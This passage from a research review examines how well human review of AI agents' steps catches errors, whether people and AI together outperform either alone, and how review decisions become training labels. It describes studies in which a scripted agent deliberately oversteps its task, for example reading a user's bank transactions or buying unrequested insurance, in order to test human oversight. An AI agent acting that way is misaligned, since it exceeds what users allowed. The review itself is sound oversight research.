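| 10 well-chosen steps, no extra attention | 0.32 | 13.6% | 0.36 |
| 10 steps chosen at random | 0.10 | 60% | 0.34 |

If the reviewer is no more attentive with ten requests than with 40, reviewing only selected steps leaves slightly more errors than reviewing everything. If the steps are chosen no better than by chance, even a much more attentive reviewer gains almost nothing. With a good choice of steps, the catch rate has to rise from 13.6% to just over 17% for selection to leave fewer errors than full review. That is a modest increase, but someone still has to show that fewer requests raise attention.

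An experiment with 113 people who did not work in software found no such rise. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), they supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group decided on only ten actions, including all seven, because a model had already allowed eight harmless ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

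At these rates, reviewing only the chosen steps would leave more errors than reviewing all of them. In the 40-step example, a person who caught 59.6% of the errors across all the steps would leave 0.16 errors, while one who caught 53.9% of those in the ten chosen steps would leave 0.23. Yan's results show that a shorter list does not by itself make people more discerning. But 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and the results do not cover sessions with hundreds of prompts, where selection should help most.

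A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions that the agent asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the seven out-of-scope actions. Every request to read private data in this simulated day went beyond the task, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking any legitimate request, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

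Plans also let people settle matters in advance. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions as much once they were visible.

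Chen and colleagues' interviews and observations suggest why. Whether people intervened depended on the controls they had and on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

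## Whether people and agents together beat either alone

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results worse. The nurse in the dose example may replace a correct order with a wrong one, so the clinic has to compare its results with and without her review. Researchers use two standards for such comparisons. Augmentation means that the person does better with the agent than alone. Synergy means that the person and the agent together do better than either alone.

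A team can achieve augmentation without synergy. Suppose the nurse alone writes 80 of 100 orders correctly and the agent alone writes 90. The nurse then reviews the agent's orders, fixes 5 of the 10 wrong ones and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones, leaving 86 correct. That is more than she would have gotten right alone, but fewer than the agent would have without her review. If she had spoiled only one right order, the team would have achieved synergy, with 94 correct.

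Many studies of agents measure only whether review improves the agent's results, which is not enough when the person is better at the task than the agent. If the agent alone got 50 of the 100 orders right and the nurse's help raised this to 65, she would still do better by writing all the orders herself. A test of synergy needs results for the person alone, the agent alone and the two together.

### What 106 earlier experiments compared

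*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Each comparison set the combination against whichever had the higher average score alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was usually no synergy. There was usually augmentation, since the combination did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations.

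People and AI together tended to beat either alone when people were better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. Combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, than on decisions.

In most of these experiments, the AI advised a person on a single decision, and the person could accept or ignore the advice. An agent does the work itself, and its reviewer may have to judge a series of steps, so the averages may not apply to agents.

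Later syntheses of language-model research do not fill this gap. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 clinical studies, in which models outperformed people in 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. These comparisons tested models against people, so they do not show how the two perform together.

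### Reviewing plans and steps in six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested review at checkpoints. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's, and acted in a simulation. It first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action.

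One group of participants could edit the plan before the agent started. A second group saw each action before it ran and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people, who earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result. The table gives the share of correct results.

| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Plan and steps |
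|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 2. Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 3. Book a TV repair | Flawed | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 4. Set alarms | Good | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 5. Book flights | Good | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 6. Plan a trip | Good | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

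Involving participants in both the plan and the steps raised average accuracy from 0.54 to 0.56, which was not a significant difference. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.06 either way. The result is consistent with a modest benefit or a small harm, but it is evidence against a large average benefit with this agent.

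The average combines opposite effects. In task 1, the agent put two currency trades into one step of the plan. The software turned each step into a single action, so it always left out one of the trades. Only people who could edit the plan were able to split the step, and most of them did not. Their success rate of 10% to 13% was still a significant improvement on zero.

In task 4 the plan was already good, and editing made it worse. Accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.75 among people who could change only the plan. It was 0.82 among those who could also review the steps, perhaps because some of them fixed the resulting errors during the run.

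Step review made a significant difference only on Task 6, a trip to Japan. The agent's plan was good, but it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants could discover this by comparing the itinerary with the task description. Step review raised accuracy from 0.06 to 0.23, so more than three-quarters of the reviewed trips were still wrong.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the steps brings more consistent benefits than involving them in the plan, but the evidence for this is thin. With step review alone, accuracy was slightly lower in four of the six tasks, although none of those drops was significant. Their main analysis of step review also left out cases where a participant had made the plan worse. This exclusion removes some of the harm that people did and raises the average for the group involved in both the plan and the steps from 0.56 to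 0.58.

Participants rarely recognised a flawed plan. Among those who could not edit the plans, 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence. The researchers paid the group with both kinds of involvement for ten minutes more than the planned thirty.

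No group did the tasks without the agent, so the study cannot show whether people did better with the agent than they would have alone. Most people could set an alarm correctly themselves, probably faster than they could review an agent's plan for doing it.

### Web agents and research agents

Magentic-UI's published task scores also lack a result for people working alone. Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. With help from a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about each task, it answered 51.9% correctly, even though it asked for help on only about a tenth of the tasks. That is still far below the roughly 92% that real people had scored on GAIA without an agent.

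A small test of CowPilot, a browser extension, did include people working alone. The extension lets a person take over from a web agent and hand control back, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as asking for help when the agent gets stuck. On five common websites, people and the agent together completed 95% of tasks, more than either did alone, and people carried out only 15.2% of the steps. This is synergy, although taking over the browser involves doing part of the work as well as reviewing it.

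Collaborative Gym is a test environment in which a person and an agent share a workspace. Real users judged the best collaborative agents' work better than that of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for writing a review of related research. This evidence is weaker because it shows that collaboration improved the agents' work, but not that the result was better than what the users could have produced alone.

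People and agents may also have different weaknesses. Tang and colleagues studied dark patterns, designs that manipulate the user, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. They built websites containing 16 of them. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a browser-using agent, on the other eight. Participants watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions, but they could not correct a step and let the agent continue.

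On average across the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The paper's text says oversight helped on 14 patterns, but its figures show an improvement on 10, no change on four and a decline on two. Each figure for a single pattern is based on only about 11 people.

This result counts as augmentation if the goal is to avoid manipulation. But people often avoided it by abandoning the task when the agent behaved unexpectedly. The study counted that as a success, even though a shopper who abandons a purchase doesn't get the product.

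Operator on its own had avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, the people overseeing it avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time, up from 33% when they worked alone. So the agent handed over the decisions that people found hardest. People also reported noticing fewer dark patterns when they oversaw the agent than when they worked alone. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

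A reviewer may also notice a problem without changing the result. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) describes a team that had to find the century in which copper first peaked at an archaeological site. One member asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to act on the request, and it submitted a date about 2,600 years too late. In another arrangement, the agent needed approval to edit the answer, and the team corrected the method in time.

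Both members of that team were language models. Kotalwar and colleagues simulated the people by instructing one model to act as a data specialist and another as a researcher. They ran each arrangement three times on 38 archaeology questions. An agent alone scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one simulated colleague lowered the score to 0.69 or 0.68, and adding both lowered it to 0.63.

The researchers then had the team write down who knew what in a shared record and decide which actions needed whose approval, which the software enforced. With both the record and these approvals, the team with both colleagues scored 0.76. It scored 0.69 with the record alone and 0.64 with only approvals that the researchers had assigned in advance.

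The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 suggests that binding approvals help when the team has agreed who should give them. The 5-point lead over the agent alone is too small to establish synergy, because each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Every member of the team ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, with different instructions, so the experiment tests how advice reaches the final answer but not what a real expert's knowledge would add.

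A data-science contest gives some idea of what experts add. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 challenges from six industries, including healthcare and insurance. Twenty-nine teams competed, using whatever AI tools they liked. Scores reflected a team's rank on each challenge, from 0 for not taking part to 1 for the best entry. The best team scored 0.860. The best agent working alone scored 0.510, behind eight teams and ahead of 21.

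The contest could not establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that people and AI together outperform either alone. No team had to work without AI. The agents had ten minutes for each challenge, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge. The researchers had also designed the data so that standard methods would do poorly. The best of 29 teams is also a demanding comparison, since a typical team did much worse than the agent.

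The teams' reports are more informative about why some did well. In the healthcare challenges, several teams compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which were not in the data. Others added lending rules they knew from banking. Teams also rejected elaborate methods the AI had proposed when these lowered the score in tests. They sometimes chose a model with a slightly worse validation score because they suspected the better-scoring one would fail on new data.

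### Medical trials

The medical trials measured people and AI more carefully, but none tested review at checkpoints. In two trials, physicians had access to an AI's opinion. Bentegeac and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and showed some of them diagnoses suggested by GPT-5. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. In a third trial, physicians reviewed finished work. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) had eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital write hospital documents from scratch or edit a language model's drafts.

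| Trial | What physicians did with the AI's work | Physicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Answered, saw suggestions, could revise | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Saw the AI's analysis before answering | 75% | 87% or 90% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Answered, then saw the AI's analysis | 75% | 87% or 90% | 82% |
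| Takayama and colleagues, discharge summaries | Edited a finished draft | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Takayama and colleagues, referrals | Edited a finished draft | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

(The Kyoto figures are quality ratings out of 10. Everett and colleagues give the AI's own score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results.)

In the kidney trial, physicians with GPT-5's suggestions scored 20 points higher than those without them, but 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone. Most of the gap with GPT-5 came from physicians keeping their own wrong answers. They corrected their answers in only 85 of the 178 cases (48%) where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right.

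Physicians gave up only 1 of 69 right answers for a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so bad advice may have misled physicians more often than 1 time in 69. Even so, their caution made them miss far more right answers than it saved.

Access to a model does not always help. Bentegeac and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which physicians who could use a language model scored only 2 points higher than those with conventional references (95% interval −4 to 8), while the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. In the kidney trial, the comparison group had no other references to consult, which may have made the AI look more helpful.

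Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to that earlier trial. The AI listed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. Physicians scored significantly higher with either version of the system than with conventional references. The AI alone scored highest, but its score is based on only 30 responses, and the paper reports no significant difference between the AI and the physicians who used it. The trial therefore shows augmentation, but it doesn't settle whether physicians and the AI together do better than either alone (synergy).

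The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the 75% for physicians alone came from the first answers of physicians who knew they would then see the AI's opinion. They may have tried less hard. In the kidney trial, physicians who were about to see a suggestion got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw one. The before-and-after gain in that trial was 32 points, compared with a 20-point difference between the groups.

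A second opinion is also less useful if the first has influenced it. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers sometimes influenced its analysis anyway. The AI could then repeat a physician's error and appear to confirm it independently.

The Kyoto trial fits the pattern of synergy, because edited drafts were rated higher than both the physicians' own documents and the unedited drafts. However, only 17 physicians completed it, and in the main analysis the gain over physicians alone was significant only for referrals. A single specialist rated each case, so nobody could check whether another would have agreed. Editing a draft took physicians about a minute less than writing their own document for summaries and nearly a minute more for referrals, but neither difference was significant.

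Editing had a different effect in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The system, g-AMIE, questions a patient without giving medical advice, then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. An experienced physician reads the note, edits it if necessary and decides whether to send the advice to the patient. The researchers tested this in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, and independent physicians judged the diagnoses before and after editing.

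The edits improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios (about 4) and made it worse in 21.7% (about 13). The same physicians also edited notes by human clinicians, without knowing who had written them. Those edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios when the author was an early-career doctor, and in about 17% when the author was a nurse practitioner or physician assistant.

The reviewing physicians therefore helped more often when the original work was weaker. The AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the other clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the human clinicians, who were working under unfamiliar restrictions.

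Having a physician review the notes has benefits beyond diagnostic accuracy. Some edits removed invented details or added advice to seek urgent care, and the physician remained accountable for the decision. Review also took about 40% less time than a full text consultation in an earlier study.

In the Kyoto trial, physicians alone wrote better documents than the model, and editing raised the quality. In the g-AMIE trial, the AI's diagnoses were already good, and editing did more harm than good. The trials differed in too many other ways to prove that the AI's performance before editing explains the different results, but the contrast fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

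### When intervention helps

Whether review improves an agent's results depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of the agent's results that are right, f the share of wrong results that the reviewer repairs, and s the share of right results that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of right results is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Review therefore improves on the agent when (1 − a)f is greater than a × s. In the 100-order example, the nurse corrected half of the wrong orders (f = 0.5) and made a tenth of the right ones wrong (s = 0.1). Her corrections raised the share of right orders by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, but her mistakes lowered it by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

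A reviewer needs to know something the agent doesn't know or hasn't used in order to fix many results and spoil few. In the trip-planning task, participants could compare the itinerary with the request, and in the data-science contest, teams knew what normal vital signs look like. A reviewer given a good alarm plan has no such advantage, so any change risks making it worse.

The reviewer also has to recognise when to use that knowledge. The trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people can gain when they do this well. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed teams, and each team chose two AI systems as teammates. On the collaborative questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

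The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have given 59.4%, and always choosing the better one, which would take perfect hindsight, would have given 77.6%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. This is synergy by a stricter standard than usual, since the teams did better than even perfect hindsight would have done with the AI answers.

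Some of this success came from the questions, which the writers designed to combine things that people find hard, such as precise recall, with things that the AI systems found hard, such as indirect cultural references. Recognising a right answer can also be easier than producing one. A quiz player who cannot name a composer may still know the right name on seeing it.

The players also had practice, and when the two AI systems disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. Teams gained little from the confidence scores, and decisions that relied on them were right only about half the time. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI system repeated the people's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

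Gor and colleagues tested access to AI answers, not review of an agent's steps. Among the studies described here, only *Plan-Then-Execute* had real people approve or change each of an agent's actions before it ran, and the average gain was close to zero. The case for step review therefore rests partly on evidence from other kinds of collaboration.

### Whether this lasts as agents improve

A better agent makes fewer errors, so a reviewer has to repair a larger share of them to improve the results. If a reviewer spoils 2% of right results, they have to repair more than 18% of the wrong ones to improve on an agent that is right 90% of the time. They have to repair more than 38% for an agent that is right 95% of the time, and more than 98% for one that is right 98% of the time. Above about 98% accuracy, the same reviewer would make the results worse on average even if they repaired every error.

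Much of the evidence comes from agents that made many mistakes for people to fix. GPT-3.5-turbo failed nearly half of the everyday tasks, and the Kyoto researchers used a small model because it responded quickly. In the data-science contest, GPT-4o scored 0.183 with a single-prompt approach, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.415 with the same approach. Luo and colleagues expect that the gap between agents and the best teams may narrow further.

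The calculation so far treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose instead that a wrong dose does 50 times as much harm as the delay from a mistaken rejection. Even if the agent is right 99% of the time, a nurse who mistakenly rejects 2% of right orders then has to stop only about 4% of wrong ones for review to be worthwhile. Review can therefore still be justified for dangerous actions when it no longer is for ordinary ones, provided that a mistaken rejection causes only a delay. But if the nurse replaces right doses with wrong ones, her mistakes do the same kind of harm as the agent's.

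A reviewer's advantage in skill is likely to shrink as agents improve, but an advantage in information can last. A better agent should convert a weight recorded as "44 lb" itself. But if the record has only "44" and the nurse knows that the clinic's scales read in pounds, the agent can't work out the unit, however good it is at arithmetic. A good agent could notice that the unit is missing and ask the nurse. Answering that question before the agent acts is easier for the nurse than finding the error afterwards.

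## How review decisions become a dataset

When the nurse changes 44 kg to 20 kg at step 2, the software can store her decision as well as act on it. Enough stored decisions make a dataset of labelled steps. Developers also build such datasets by asking people to judge steps after an agent has finished.

### The record of one verdict

A full record of the nurse's decision has eight fields:

| Field | Entry for step 2 |
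|---|---|
| Task | Work out the child's dose and draft the order |
| Preceding steps | Step 1: read the child's weight, 44 lb |
| Proposed step | Record weight: 44 kg |
| Verdict | Corrected by the reviewer |
| Corrected step | Record weight: 20 kg |
| Reason | "The 44 is in pounds." |
| Reviewer | Nurse 12 |
| Time | 09:14:32, 21 seconds after the request appeared |

Without step 1, nobody could tell later that 44 kg was wrong. If the software saved only the corrected step, the dataset would lack the mistake that a model needs to learn to recognise. The recorded reason distinguishes a unit error from a typing error. The reviewer's identity lets developers compare reviewers' work, and the time shows whether they approved a step after a minute or a second.

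Developers still have to turn the verdict into a label. The nurse's edit gives two labels, one marking "44 kg" as wrong and one marking "20 kg" as right. A rejection is harder to interpret. She might reject a correct order because the doctor has just changed the treatment, and a developer who doesn't know her reason could easily label that order as wrong.

### Labelling a step that inherits an error

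The multiplication at step 4 is correct, since 44 times 15 is 660, but 660 mg is the wrong dose for this child. A labeller needs a rule for such steps, and different rules give different labels:

| Labelling rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the step follow from the earlier ones? | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Is the result right for the patient? | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
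| Stop at the first wrong step | Right | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |

The first rule shows exactly where the reasoning failed, but it marks an order for more than twice the correct dose as right. The second rule marks that order as wrong, but it also marks the correct multiplication as wrong. A model trained on many such labels could learn to treat correct arithmetic as a likely error.

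Stopping the labelling at the first wrong step avoids the choice. Lightman and colleagues used this rule for most of PRM800K, their collection of step labels for mathematics. They point out that when a problem has no easily checked answer, reviewers judge a solution by looking for its first mistake, so labelling the steps up to that point takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. But nobody labels the later steps, so step 3 gets no label although it is right, and the dataset contains no examples of a model noticing its mistake and recovering, which agents sometimes do.

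A dataset can also store both judgements. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, grade whole runs this way. A process score measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task, and a separate yes-or-no label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They write the process criteria to be independent, so that an agent that makes one early mistake does not lose points for it again under every later criterion. The dose agent would lose points for the weight but not for the dose rule or the multiplication, and its outcome label would be "no".

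### Building PRM800K

A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions for PRM800K, putting each step on its own line so that software could separate the steps. People then marked the steps as positive (right), neutral or negative (wrong). The labellers knew the correct final answer, which could alert them to their own misunderstandings. The researchers withheld worked solutions because these might have biased labellers towards one method.

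The labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a right step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is labelled wrong, so a correct step with a calculation that is hard to check gets the same label as a false one. The paper's main text instead describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or one that is valid but a poor idea. Anyone who uses the data has to decide whether to count neutral steps as right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting them as right.

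Collection had two phases. In the first, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step. If all were wrong, a labeller could write a better one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen correct step. This often led to long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress, and labellers spent much of their time on repetitive material. The first phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

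In the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers divided this phase into ten rounds, which they call generations. In each generation, they produced many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current process reward model, and gave labellers the highest-rated of those with a wrong final answer. They then retrained the reward model on the new labels before the next generation.

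The researchers preferred these convincing wrong answers because, when the reward model rates a wrong solution highly, it has misjudged at least one step, and a human label can show which. Labelling an obvious error would improve the model much less. In experiments where a large reward model stood in for the human labellers, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as selecting them at random. The evidence for retraining the model during data collection is weaker, because a preliminary test in the same experiments was unstable and brought no benefit.

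The selection also made the dataset unrepresentative. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first. PRM800K therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model made mistakes in ordinary use. Overall, 73.1% of the labelled steps are still right, because a solution usually contains several good steps before its first bad one.

To check labellers' work, the researchers prepared problems on which they had already marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call wrong. Before the second phase, each labeller answered 30 of these problems, and only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. In each generation, the researchers hid 10 to 20 more such problems among the ordinary ones. They dismissed labellers whose work declined too much and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

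The PRM800K training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, out of 1,085,590 labels collected on 101,599 solutions. The filter removed quality-control labels and labels from tasks that a labeller could not complete, about a quarter of the total, but it did not check the labels for mistakes. The dataset's quality depends mainly on how the researchers selected and monitored labellers, and a candidate could pass the entrance test while disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of it.

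### Labels and corrections for agents

An agent's step can be harder to judge than a line of mathematics, because whether a tap on a screen helps may depend on what the next screen shows. For *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected labels for the actions of agents that operate a phone. Annotators saw a screen and an action and judged whether the action helped or hindered carrying out the user's instruction. They could also press a button marked "unsure", and the researchers discarded those cases, keeping 52,000 labelled actions. Half came from complete runs, which include situations that arise late in a task, and half from single screens in a wider range of apps.

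Dropping the unsure cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes many of the steps where a model most needs guidance. In the dose example, an annotator who saw "44 kg" without step 1 might reasonably press "unsure". The dataset would then lose the agent's most important mistake, although an annotator who saw step 1 could have labelled it.

Experts checked 100 randomly chosen labels from each source and found that 98% of the human labels were correct, compared with 86% of GPT-4o's labels and 92% of its labels when it had improved instructions. The gap between the human labels and the better GPT-4o set is only six labels, so its true size is uncertain. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better.

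In this dataset, people supplied only the verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the reasons afterwards because this was cheaper, so a reason may not match the annotator's. A nurse might mark "44 kg" as wrong because of the unit, and a model given only her verdict might explain that the weight should have a decimal place. Training on that record would reinforce the false explanation along with the correct verdict.

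Labels can describe a step in more detail than right or wrong. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 773 traces of agents doing tasks such as identifying an unknown chemical. They used 19 markers: six for good behaviour, one for unremarkable steps and twelve for faults. The annotation tool took them through each trace in order and accepted it only when every eligible step had a marker. One marker, "missing validation", is for a check that the agent should have made but did not. Step 2 of the dose calculation could have both this marker and "wrong reasoning", which would give a developer more information than "wrong" alone.

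In other projects, people correct the steps directly. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 828 tasks that require an agent to interpret images or video using tools. A model wrote each question and a full solution, and reviewers edited both. Their web tool shows the image in the middle and the reasoning beside it, with every field open to editing. When satisfied, the reviewer ticks "Mark as verified". The exported file highlights each changed cell, so the model's errors remain visible after correction. Reviewers handled about 50 samples an hour.

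Agent-X's annotators also had to correct errors carried over from earlier steps. In one trace, the model identified penguins, looked up the weight of a humpback whale and gave the answer as 5,000 penguins. An annotator corrected the species and recalculated everything that depended on it, which gave five whales. Similarly, an annotator who corrected the child's weight would also change 660 mg to 300 mg. The resulting trace is right throughout, but the new steps are partly the annotator's work, so they no longer show what the agent would have done.

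Corrections can also accumulate as a by-product of ordinary work. *Saarthi for AGI* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes Saarthi, a system of agents for the formal verification of computer chips, which means proving mathematically that a design behaves as intended. The agents translate requirements into precise statements that software can test against the design. If they fail to settle on a statement within a set number of attempts, an engineer steps in. The system logs the corrected or approved output along with the original prompt, its context, the type of error and the kind of repair.

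The developers use this log to adjust the agents' prompts, add templates for requirements the system did not cover and repair recurring defects. These changes affect the agents' instructions and materials but not the underlying models. The system also keeps a list of past mistakes for the agents to read. One entry concerns a rule that a signal must receive an answer within two clock cycles unless there is an error. The agent had allowed three cycles, used the wrong edge of the clock signal and misread the exception. The entry contains the requirement, the faulty statement, an explanation of all three mistakes and the corrected statement, so it has most of the fields in the nurse's record.

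A log that starts when agents get stuck will miss the mistakes they make confidently, such as the wrong weight at step 2.

### What "verified" can mean

CUAVerifierBench, the dataset that Rosset and colleagues released with their grading system, contains 246 runs by an agent that operates a web browser. People judged whole runs instead of steps. The company's own experts labelled 140 of the runs, and outside annotators labelled the other 106. All of the datasets described so far involved human checking, but the amount of it varied a great deal:

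| Dataset | What people judged | How others checked their judgements |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Steps up to the first wrong one | Entrance test and hidden test questions |
| GUI-Shepherd | Single actions | Spot checks, including 100 labels for an accuracy estimate |
| Agent-X | Whole traces, which they could edit | A log of edits for comparing annotators |
| AI-scientist traces | Each eligible step | Joint practice, then one expert per trace |
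| CUAVerifierBench, outside annotators | Whole runs | Two people per run and a third to break ties |
| Saarthi's log | Outputs from the agents | Software tests of the chip design |

(The software tests show whether a chip obeys a statement. They can't establish that the statement expresses what the designers wanted.)

Reviewers can approve a trace that contains serious errors. At fifty samples an hour, an Agent-X reviewer has 72 seconds for each one. Ashraf and colleagues state that their process makes every released trace logically coherent and numerically sound, but an example in their paper fails on both counts. It asks for the highest point on the surface z = sin(x²) + cos(y²). The trace reports a height of 0.24 at x = 2 and y = 3, but the final answer places the point at y = 0. The height at y = 3 would be about −1.67. The figure of 0.24 is correct for y = 0, but that isn't the highest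 point either, because the surface rises to 2 near x = 1.25, y = 0. One bad example isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but anyone who used this trace as a model answer would penalise an agent for answering correctly.

Having two people label the same steps provides a better check, provided that the measure of agreement suits the data. Suppose two nurses each review 100 steps and each marks five as wrong, but not the same five. They agree on 90 steps, so their agreement is 90%, yet they do not agree on a single error. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

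κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. For the two nurses, pₑ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and κ is about −0.05. A κ of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the nurses agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

Similarly, the main percentages in the paper on AI-scientist traces come from a second set of labels, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced for 626 traces, and not from the experts' markers. These percentages include the finding that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. Three experts reviewed the model's labels on 25 of the 626 traces. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067.

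Ríos-García and colleagues argue that kappa is misleadingly low here because the experts accepted nearly all the labels. They prefer an adjusted measure, 2pₒ − 1 for two categories, which gives 0.853. Kappa is indeed unreliable when one answer is very common, but the adjusted measure only rescales the raw agreement. The two nurses would score 0.80 on it, although they found no error in common. The experts' individual rejection rates are more informative. One expert rejected about 13% of the links the machine had drawn between steps, while another rejected 0.2%. The check therefore shows that experts seldom objected to the machine's labels, but not that they could agree on which labels were wrong.

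People also tend to agree less about reasoning than about results. The outside annotators of CUAVerifierBench had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 on whether a run had succeeded, and 0.36 to 0.45 on how well the agent had carried it out. In a comparison of two language models and human graders on Agent-X, kappa was 1.00 for final answers, 0.31 for whether the reasoning covered everything essential and 0.09 for whether it followed the same plan as the reference solution. The perfect score deserves some caution, because on a sample of tasks the human graders rated most models' final answers far higher than the automatic graders did on the full set. The 0.09 may be low because good solutions can take different routes and graders may disagree about how much difference to allow.

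Some disagreement comes from different definitions of success. When a user asks an agent to book a table through one website and the agent books the same table through another, Rosset and colleagues count the run as a success unless the user insisted on the website. They count an unrequested purchase as a failure. They applied their rules to 30 runs that expert annotators had labelled as successful in an earlier dataset, AgentRewardBench, and judged 8 to be failures. The original annotators may have mislabelled some of the 8, and stricter rules may explain others. A dataset's labels are therefore difficult to interpret without the instructions its annotators followed.

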